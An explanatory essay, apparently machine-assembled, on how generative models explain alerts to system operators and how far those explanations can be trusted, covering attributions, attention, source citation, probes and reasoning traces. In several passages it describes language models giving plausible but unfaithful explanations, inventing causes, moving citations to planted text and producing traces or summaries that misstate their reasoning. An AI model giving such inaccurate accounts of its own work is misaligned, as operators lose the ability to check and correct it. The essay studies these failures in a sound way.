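# Explaining the decisions of generative models to operators, and what explanations do to trust and remediation

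## What operators need explained, and the case for explaining it

Generative models are machine-learning models that learn to produce data such as text, images or sensor readings. They include autoencoders (neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input) and large language models. Companies now use such models to report on running systems such as data networks, power plants and cloud services. The operator, the person responsible for the system, must act on the report or reject it. The report usually concerns an anomaly, an observation that departs from the system's normal behaviour enough for some program to flag it. Along with the alert, the operator may get a diagnosis, a proposed remediation (the action that removes the fault or its effects) and an explanation.

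The builders of these tools hope that explanations will lead operators to believe the model when it is right, overrule it when it is wrong, and repair faults better as a result. Much of the research behind that hope concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "malicious" and "benign", and many of the experiments tested lay people. A large part of the difficulty is judging how far the findings apply to operators who work with generative models.

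### Many alerts, few of them real

The clearest figures on operators' workload come from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts per centre per day, of which 62% get no attention. If one analyst were on duty at all times and looked at only the remaining 38%, each alert would get just under a minute. Centres usually divide the work into three tiers. The first validates alerts and judges their severity, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for threats and does forensic work. The entry-level staff in the first tier therefore make the earliest decision about an alert, under the worst time pressure.

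Most of what they see is harmless. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 works, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts had a link to a true attack. At such a base rate even a very good model is usually wrong when it raises the alarm. Suppose that a screening model catches 99% of the real attacks among these alerts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged alert is a real attack is

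(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. An operator who sees nothing but the flag has good reason to disbelieve it, and will be right to do so 99 times out of 100. The operator needs some further information that separates the one real attack from the 99 false alarms, and an explanation is one candidate for supplying it.

Without such help, analysts find their own ways to cope. Ndichu and colleagues list rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score, all of which leave gaps that a capable attacker can use. Operators still answer for the result, and either a missed intrusion or a needless shutdown may seriously harm the organisation. A power grid controller may see far fewer alerts than a SOC analyst, but may have to decide from one of them whether to cut supply to a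 district.

### What the generative model does

A generative model can enter this work in three different roles, and the word "explanation" means something different in each.

A generative model can detect the anomaly itself. Engineers train an autoencoder on readings from normal operation. The network compresses each reading into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. It rebuilds familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the gap between the original and the rebuilt version serves as an anomaly score, and a score above a threshold raises an alert. A language model that has learned from a system's logs can similarly flag entries to which it assigns a very low probability. In both cases the generative model made the decision, so an explanation has to account for a number the model computed.

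A language model can also put another detector's result into words. A classifier or a hand-written rule raises the alert, and the language model turns it into a readable paragraph, perhaps using an attribution (a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output). The language model took no part in the detection, so if the operator asks it why the alert fired, it can only pass on the explanation it was given or guess. It can also introduce errors of its own. In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can distort a sound attribution when they narrate it, by over-interpreting it, leaving parts out or inventing causes. They recommend constrained prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step.

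A language model can also work as an agent that investigates an alert. It chooses a query to run on the logs or metrics, reads the result, chooses the next query, and ends with a diagnosis and a proposed fix, such as restarting a service, blocking an address, or undoing the last configuration change. It makes many decisions along the way, including which evidence to fetch and when to stop looking, and an explanation of the final diagnosis may cover few of them.

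### Why the model raised the alert, and what happened

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate explanation methods with a single log entry, which also shows the difference between two things operators may want explained. At 10:41 one January morning, a machine named host01 recorded "Failed password for invalid user 'admin' from IP 192.168.3.45". The attempt came from port 49538 over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer. "Invalid user" means that host01 has no account named "admin".

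Rastogi and colleagues describe how eight attribution methods would explain an alert on this entry, and the eight accounts are very similar. Nearly all point to some mixture of the failed password, the invalid user, the name "admin" and the address. One also mentions repeated attempts and a rare address, neither of which a single log entry can show. All eight explain the decision by identifying what in the model or its input produced the output. An explanation of the event would identify what went wrong in the monitored system, which the entry doesn't show. Somebody may be guessing passwords, a colleague may have mistyped a name, or a scheduled job may still use an account that no longer exists. Addresses that begin with 192.168 are reserved for private networks, which is evidence against a direct attack from the internet but is consistent with an intruder who has already taken over a machine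 inside.

The explanation of the decision can be right while the explanation of the event is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose that an explanation correctly identifies "invalid user" and "admin" as the words the detector reacted to, but wrongly attributes them to an outside attacker guessing passwords. The actual cause is a backup job on a neighbouring server that still uses an account somebody deleted last week, so an operator who blocks the address will stop the backups.

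Suppose an intruder on a hijacked laptop really is trying common usernames. The explanation describes this accurately but wrongly gives the username as the reason for the alert. The detector reacted to the port number, which the connecting computer picks almost at random and which happened to be rare in the training data. The operator correctly isolates the laptop but comes away believing that the detector recognises suspicious usernames. When the next intruder's computer picks a more common port, the detector raises no alert.

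In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. In the case of the hijacked laptop, the username is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The port number would have been faithful, but most analysts would have found it absurd. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

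Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay person even when a specialist would notice faulty reasoning, which is one reason to be careful with experiments on lay participants. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral-style treatment of the question, describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it regards validating faithfulness as an open problem.

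Groundedness is the degree to which retrieved evidence supports the claims in an explanation. People easily mistake it for faithfulness, which is harder to check. The explanation that cites the username is well grounded because the log contains the name "admin", but it is unfaithful if the port number drove the score.

### The argument for explanations

The case for giving operators explanations can be stated as an argument with four premises. Its advocates seldom state it in full, but most work in this area seems to rely on something like it.

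Premise 1: The explanation is true to the model, in that it reports what actually determined the output.

Premise 2: The explanation is right about the anomaly, and the operator understands it.

The third premise in the case for explaining the model's decisions is that an operator who understands the explanation will come to trust the model when it is correct and distrust it when it is not.

Premise 4: An operator whose trust is better placed carries out better remediation.

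Conclusion: Explanations improve remediation.

Evidence for one premise does little to support the others. For example, if analysts rate an explanation as clear, their ratings support half of premise 2 but don't show that the explanation was correct.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is probably also the easiest to take for granted. Trust here is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. An organisation wants appropriate reliance, meaning that its operators follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can bring this about only if it looks different in the two cases. If the explanation of a wrong diagnosis is as convincing as that of a right one, operators trust the model more whether or not it is right, and they follow more bad advice than before (over-reliance). Herrewijnen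 and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The SOC analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed were willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

Premise 4 can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An operator may rightly believe a diagnosis and still choose the wrong repair, or lack the authority to make it. The fault also persists while the operator reads the explanation. Rastogi and colleagues use the term "explanation friction" for a mismatch between the form of an explanation and the situation of its reader. For example, a long text that helps a third-tier forensic analyst hinders a first-tier analyst who has seconds to decide.

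The case for explanations need not depend on trust. An operator who learns that a backup job uses a deleted account knows what to repair, whatever they think of the model. Premise 2 alone might therefore provide most of the support for the conclusion, and a study that found no change in trust would not show that the explanations were useless.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this argument into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, though only "where applicable". Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, watch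 for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. These duties correspond roughly to premises 2 and 3, but neither article expressly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act puts the duty of awareness on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

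Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Most systems in service by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, of which only one, on quality management, had appeared by that month.

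Many operators' tools will fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples from draft guidelines, counts anomaly detection in a power grid as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes tools that only monitor cybersecurity, trouble-ticket tools and precautionary warnings of outages. It also excludes grid anomaly detection that merely "enriches" a human operator's decisions, and it is hard to see how a provider would tell this apart from the high-risk case.

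### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

Premise 1 may be unnecessary. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a language model's explanation of its own output as an argument, rather than read it as a report on the model's reasoning. In the backup example, if the model writes that a job on 192.168.3.45 still uses a deleted account, the operator can check the job's configuration. If the account name is there, the claim is true, however the model arrived at it.

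Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, built a system in this spirit at Amazon Web Services. They compare it to a financial audit, in which the auditor inspects the receipts and does not ask the company whether its accounts are honest. An agent that runs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet calls several tools and makes a recommendation. A separate program, which generates no text with a language model, then ranks the tool results for the user. By default it gives each result the score

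S = 0.40 × FA + 0.30 × AVG + 0.20 × PERSIST + 0.10 × DEPTH,

where FA is the result's similarity in meaning to the final answer, AVG its average similarity to the agent's reasoning steps, PERSIST the share of those steps that it resembles beyond a threshold, and DEPTH a bonus for results with few steps between them and the answer. Of 50 participants, half of them students and half professionals in AI development, 92% rated the ranked evidence as helpful for understanding and trusting the recommendation. The tasks were career advice, investment and travel planning with made-up data, so this says little about operators, and a rating of helpfulness does not show that anybody caught an error.

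Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores are not causal. A source gets a high score for resembling the answer, even if the agent never used it. In the investment example, the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, and they take the order as a sign that the agent gave company finances more weight than news. A difference of 0.04 in similarity is weak evidence for that. Their better evidence comes from removing sources. When they excluded a student's social media profile, the top-ranked source in the career example, and ran the agent again, its recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist. This tests what the output depended on, so it is a test of faithfulness. Premise 1 is therefore needed even for a system designed to show evidence instead of reasons, to establish that it shows the right evidence.

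The objection succeeds for claims about the event that an operator can check and has time to check. Operators with a minute or less per alert will often not have that time. Checking also covers only the evidence shown, so every citation may be accurate even though the agent left out a record that would have changed the diagnosis. When an autoencoder flags a plant because forty sensor readings look odd in combination, there may be no document to open. The operator has an attribution indicating which sensors mattered, and if it is unfaithful, the operator may inspect the wrong pump first.

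Herrewijnen and colleagues also ultimately keep the requirement. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems too strong, and it fits poorly with their advice to treat explanations as arguments. An operator who has found the deleted account in the configuration file can safely correct the file. But the operator cannot decide on that basis whether to believe the model next time without looking, or whether to let it make such repairs alone. Those decisions depend on how the model reaches its outputs, so premise 1 remains necessary for them.

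## Explanations computed from the model: attributions, sources and internal features

Language models are poor at reporting what their answers were based on, so asking them gives an operator little help in deciding whether to believe them next time. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, 200 questions, each with a set of documents, and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. They then removed the documents one at a time and measured the change. The model had picked the right document on only 26% of the questions.

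Researchers can instead compute an explanation by changing the model's input and recording how the output changes, or by reading the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The result depends on what the model does rather than what it writes about itself, so premise 1 is more likely to hold. But these methods rest on assumptions that operators rarely see, such as what it means for part of an input to be missing.

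### Dividing a score among the features

Take the SSH log entry again, in which host01 recorded a failed password for the invalid user "admin". Suppose that a detector gives it these scores, depending on which of two features are present:

| Features present | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "Failed password" only | 0.4 |
| "Invalid user" only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

"Failed password" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if "invalid user" is already there, so it isn't obvious what its contribution is. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the average over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, now one of the standard attribution methods. The formula for feature i is

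φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where F is the set of all features, S is any subset that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features there are two orderings, each with a weight of one half:

φ("failed password") = ½ (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

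φ("invalid user") = ½ (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it along with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

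An operator would probably see this as two bars, which show that both phrases raised the score and that "failed password" raised it more. The bars don't show that half of the rise came from the combination. Separately the phrases add 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 appears only when they occur together, so the formula splits it equally between them. Without "failed password" the score would have been 0.2, but an operator might subtract its bar from the score and get 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The bars also don't show whether anybody was attacking host01.

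The arithmetic depends on knowing the score for an entry with a feature missing, but most detectors can't process an incomplete entry, so the software has to fill in a value. It can use values from other log entries regardless of what the rest of the entry contains, which may produce entries that never occur. Or it can use only values that fit the rest of the entry, which keeps the input realistic but may give credit to a feature the detector ignores if that feature usually accompanies one it uses. The two methods agree only if the features are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, and features in logs seldom are.

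An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features, which means about 1.1 trillion subsets for a plant with 40 sensors. Practical versions therefore score a sample of the subsets and estimate the rest.

As one would expect, attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rastogi and colleagues' eight illustrative accounts of the SSH entry are nearly identical, but real outputs would probably be less uniform. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them. A bar chart shown to an operator is therefore incomplete unless the tool also names the method and the replacement values.

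### Following the gradient

If the model is a neural network and its owner can access its internals, using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every input at once.

The plain gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, entirely because of x. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a gradient of about 0.034, so x appears to hardly matter if judged by the gradient. A detector that already assigns an attack a probability near 1 can have the same problem.

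Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by measuring the gradient along the whole way up. The user chooses a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, or for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. The software moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

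IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example this gives 0.993, as it should. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can both satisfy this sum and still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because the smaller input alone determines the output. Shapley values assign half to each, because the output stays at zero unless both inputs rise. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, and mathematically it is. But if the inputs were flows through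 two valves, an operator using integrated gradients would check only the first valve, while one using Shapley values would check both.

Companies that rent a model through an interface often see only its inputs and outputs, so they cannot compute gradients. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, use leave-one-out in this situation. They delete one word, run the model again, and measure the word's importance by how much the probability of the original answer falls. A text of n words takes n + 1 queries. On the SSH scores, leave-one-out would give "failed password" 0.7 and "invalid user" 0.5. These add up to more than the score itself because the method counts the effect of the combination twice.

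Zhang and colleagues tested how easily such explanations change by making small edits to film reviews and news items, such as typing errors, deleted words and changes of order. They recorded how often the word ranked most important changed. On average, it changed in 47% of cases for two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four generative models. The largest generative model, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. This is encouraging for operators who work with untidy tickets and notes, but the generative models were also at least fifty times larger than the classifiers, so the difference may not be due to the type of model. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a method that always named the first word of the text would be very stable.

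### The dispute over attention

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation of a language model's decision. A transformer, the usual design for such models, computes these weights at each step, and they determine how much information it takes from each of the other words. They are positive and sum to one, and software can colour the words by them. If "admin" has a high weight, it seems natural to say that the model based its decision on "admin".

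Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found two problems with using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and for many predictions a very different set of weights led to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that the test has to involve the rest of the model. Because the alternative weights did badly in one of their tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that Jain and Wallace had not disproved the usefulness of attention for explanation.

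The main question seems to be whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. If different weights could have produced the same alert, the weights don't show what the alert required. They may still describe how this model, with its actual parameters, produced the alert. The stricter standard matters more for operators, because someone who sees "admin" in red will assume that another username would have made a difference.

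Much of this evidence comes from classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Work on generative models has moved towards combining attention weights with removal tests. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns from many examples how to combine attention weights to predict the effect of removing part of the input. This takes much less computation than running a removal test each time, but it misses interactions between parts of the input, which would account for half of the rise in the SSH example.

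User studies offer little support for attention displays. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, restricted their human study to tasks in which attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it could not serve as an explanation that increases trust and reliance. Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyExplainerBot*, tested a task closer to an operator's work, reviewing anomalies in log files. A RoBERTa classifier flagged the anomalies, one tab showed its attention weights and attributions, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a report. Of the 13 participants, seven did not use the visualisations or did not find them useful, and four rated them very useful. The group included three software developers, three machine-learning engineers or researchers, two system administrators and one security analyst. The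 displays often timed out or showed raw HTML, so the results partly reflect software faults.

Most participants found the chatbot's written explanations helpful, especially the suggested actions. But the explanation report lists the words with the highest attention, averaged over the whole classifier, so the doubts about attention also apply to it, and readers of the written explanations have no way to see those doubts.

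### When the output is a paragraph

A detector's score is one number, but a language model that diagnoses the alert might write a sentence such as "The failed login came from a backup job that still uses a deleted account". The model writes the sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Each token therefore has its own probability and attribution, and a tool has to combine a dozen or more of these before it can show the operator anything about the sentence as a whole.

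The usual way is to explain the probability of the whole sentence. For a response R made up of tokens r₁ to r_T, with context C and question Q,

log p(R | C, Q) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

The software removes part of the context, computes this sum again for the same sentence, and takes the difference. "The" and "that" count in the same way as "backup" and "deleted", although the operator cares only about the last two. Other ways of combining tokens have similar problems. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), taking each input's maximum attribution across a response's tokens gives a noisy picture, and taking the average dilutes the important words with the many linking words. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes single words, such as a number, a year or a name, and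 reports accuracy 11–23% better than earlier methods on four benchmarks. Attributing single words probably suits operators better, since the part of a diagnosis they can check is often one address or one account name.

Adding up token attributions also ignores how information reached a token. Suppose an agent writes "the backup configuration still names admin" and then concludes "so this is not an attack". The conclusion draws 20% of its influence from the log entry and 80% from the agent's earlier sentence, which in turn drew 90% from the configuration file and 10% from the log entry. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would attribute the conclusion entirely to the log entry. Tracing the influence back through the earlier sentence gives the configuration file 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the log entry 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

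Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for whole answers. They put the direct influences in a matrix A, in which each generated token's row sums to one, and compute the total influence as A(I − A)⁻¹, which adds up the influence along paths of every length. On Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, this made attributions more faithful by their measures, with average gains of up to 40%. They had to drop negative influences to keep the calculation stable, so an operator won't see in the graph a log entry that counted against the diagnosis, even though that may be the most important entry to read.

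### Which source led to the statement

Operators' tools often retrieve documents, such as log extracts, runbooks or old tickets, and base the answer on them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a configuration file and blames the wrong job, there may be no source that supports the claim, but a contributive method should still point to that file. This is more useful to somebody trying to find out why the diagnosis was wrong.

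ContextCite attributes a statement to sources by removing random subsets of them and computing how probable the original statement still is each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources are present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution. A statement usually depends on only a few sources, so a small number of runs can be enough. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

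Exact leave-one-out needs one run per token, which is impractical for a prompt containing a day of logs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Google Research give an algorithm whose number of runs grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the accepted error, and does not increase with prompt length. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can do substantially better. The guarantee assumes that the joint effects of many tokens fade quickly, which they checked on a small Llama model. The method also needs access to the model's gradients.

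Logs are very repetitive. If forty entries record the same failed login, removing any one of them changes the model's output almost not at all, so each gets a score near zero even though together they determined the output. Faster calculation does not fix this. Somebody has to group the entries into one source first.

Attribution scores can change when a model has already learned the content of a passage in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some of the material that later appeared in their context and compared the attributions before and after. With Llama 3 8B, the before and after rankings from four methods overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A passage that supported the answer could get a low score because the model could now answer without it. On 1,987 cybersecurity questions,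 the scores also could not reliably separate passages the model had learned in training from new ones.

Whether such attributions are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on the question being asked. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score accurately reflects how much the output depended on it. The score misleads only an operator who takes it to mean that the document is irrelevant and discards evidence that could confirm the diagnosis.

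Many tools skip these calculations and let the model write its own citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how reliable such citations are. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again, with the original source still in place. In one case the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker but moved its citation from the actor's biography to the plot of a Batman cartoon. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search for correct answers did no better overall.

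This shows how easily matching words lead to a citation, which is only indirect evidence about citations nobody tampered with. But an operator's documents often share the same words. Ten tickets may mention host01 and "failed password", and a citation to any of them would look right.

According to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of an agent that queries databases, removing a tool to see how much it mattered as a source gives an ambiguous result, because the tool may also be the agent's only view of the system. An agent without its log-query tool loses both the ability to query and the information its queries would have returned. The operator therefore can't tell from a large drop in performance which loss mattered.

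### Looking inside the model

Some questions are easier to approach through the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from these activations. The probes in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) predict whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. They attributed 92% of answers to memory when the context was irrelevant to a fact the model knew, and 87.1% to the context when either source alone would have been enough.

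This result may explain part of what Trinh and colleagues found, though the experiments differ. The model can read the answer from the passage and still give the same answer from memory when the passage is removed. Removing the passage therefore measures whether the model needed it, not whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, which is what a probe tries to measure.

An operator could use such a probe to flag diagnoses that come from the model's general knowledge rather than from the logs. Its designers found that the model made more errors when it used the wrong source, up to about 70% more when it relied on misleading context and about 30% more when it relied on memory but needed the context. They tested it on questions about encyclopaedia passages, so the figures for log analysis could be quite different.

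Unlike probes, which find only what they were trained to find, sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified in advance. They learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many thousands, and researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds to log entries with uncommon ports might be labeled "rare port". An attribution graph connects these features from layer to layer and estimates how much each contributed to the output. In principle, the graph could show that a detector reacted to the port and not the username, but the labels are people's guesses, and the graph omits whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

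Researchers have also trained language models to turn another model's activations into sentences. Operators can read these more easily than the other outputs, but are perhaps also more likely to overrate them, because the sentences are themselves generated text and may be fluent but wrong.

Checking any of these accounts requires intervening on the model, for example by suppressing the "rare port" feature to see whether the alert disappears. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), such interventions take one run of the model for each component, which can be too much computation to be practical, and the gradient shortcuts that replace them can be unreliable. Interventions also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents the model usually lacks. For now, these methods are more useful to the people who build operators' tools than to the operators.

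### Testing an attribution by deletion

The standard test of faithfulness for attributions follows the same logic. If the features at the top of the list really determined the output, replacing them should change it. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used a version of this deletion test to check SHAP attributions for a drone intrusion classifier. They replace the k top-ranked features, S_k, with values drawn from the training data and measure the fall in the probability of the original class y:

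Δ_k = p_y(x) − E[ p_y(x with S_k replaced) ]

The expectation E is the average over the values drawn. They compute this for the top one, two, three, four and five features, and the faithfulness score is the mean of the five results.

In the SSH example, we assume that the detector's score is the probability of an attack and that the replacement values never contain the suspicious phrases. If "failed password" is ranked first, it is replaced first, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a fall of 0.7. Replacing both phrases gives a fall of 0.8, so the mean fall is 0.75. An attribution that ranked "invalid user" first would produce falls of 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65. The ranking whose first feature matters more correctly gets the higher mean. A mean of 0.75 tells us little without such a comparison, ideally with a random ranking, because a fragile model may change its output whichever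 features are replaced.

The weakness of the test is that replaced inputs may be unrealistic. Changing "failed" to "accepted" in the SSH entry would record an accepted password for a user who does not exist, which no properly working server should write. Such an entry is new to the detector, so if its score falls, it may be because the word mattered or because the entry is nonsense. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. Nguyen and colleagues allow only values that occur in the data, which excludes impossible values but not impossible combinations.

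Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to delete the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model on what is left, and see whether its accuracy falls by more than after random deletions. Because the new model is trained on data with gaps, its accuracy doesn't fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar. But this method takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one being explained. If two fields in a log carry the same information and the old detector used only one, the new detector will learn to use the other. Its accuracy will then not fall, so an attribution that is perfectly faithful to the old detector will fail the test.

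*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of changes to the input to within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. This definition seems right, but it makes faithfulness the responsibility of whoever trains the model, because an operator's employer can't add that training afterwards to a model it rents.

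Attribution methods can also be tested against a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. A vendor could train a copy of its detector to react to a rare port number and see whether the explanation highlights the port or the username. An attribution method that highlights "admin" in that test would also have misled the analyst with the hijacked laptop.

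## Explanations the model writes about itself, and whether they are faithful

A language model can also explain itself in words. This requires no access to the model's internals and no extra runs, so even a company that rents its model can offer such explanations. Llama-3.1-70B did poorly at naming the document that mattered most, which is a reason for caution about these explanations, but that result covers only one narrow question. The text an operator reads can be produced in four different ways, and the claims it supports about the model depend on how it was produced.

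### Four kinds of written account

Suppose an agent investigates the SSH alert from host01 and attributes it to a backup job that still uses a deleted account. The operator may see a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation, or a record of what the agent did.

The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its answer. Each token depends on those before it, so the trace is part of the input to the answer. If the agent compares the login times with the backup schedule in its trace, that comparison could have affected the diagnosis, but it may not have, or not in the way a reader would assume. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which traces led to correct answers without having any meaning a human could follow.

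Operators who use the leading commercial models usually see a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the trace and show what appears to be a condensed version. The summary is a second generated text, so the operator can learn about the model from it only if the trace is faithful and the summary is accurate. The trace might mention only once, in several hundred lines, that a colleague had already blamed the backup job in a note. A summary could easily omit that line, and the operator would have no way to notice.

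A model writes a post-hoc explanation after the answer is settled, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A different model can also write it. In Palod and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications for answers that DeepSeek-R1 had given, including the wrong ones. Such an explanation may be right about host01, and may even describe the model that gave the answer correctly, but the way it was produced doesn't ensure either.

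Ordinary software records what the agent did by logging each tool call and its result. The log can establish that the agent opened the backup configuration before answering, and what the file contained, but not that the agent used what it read. It is also the simplest way to catch an invented step. If the trace cites a configuration file but the log shows that the agent never opened one, the operator knows that something is wrong. Anbalagan and colleagues regard a model's own account of its reasoning as a status update that nobody can audit. Their system ranks tool results for the user but also displays a short prose rationale next to them, so users still have to distinguish the rationale from the evidence.

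### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers plant a known influence in the prompt, much as they plant one in the training data to test attributions. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

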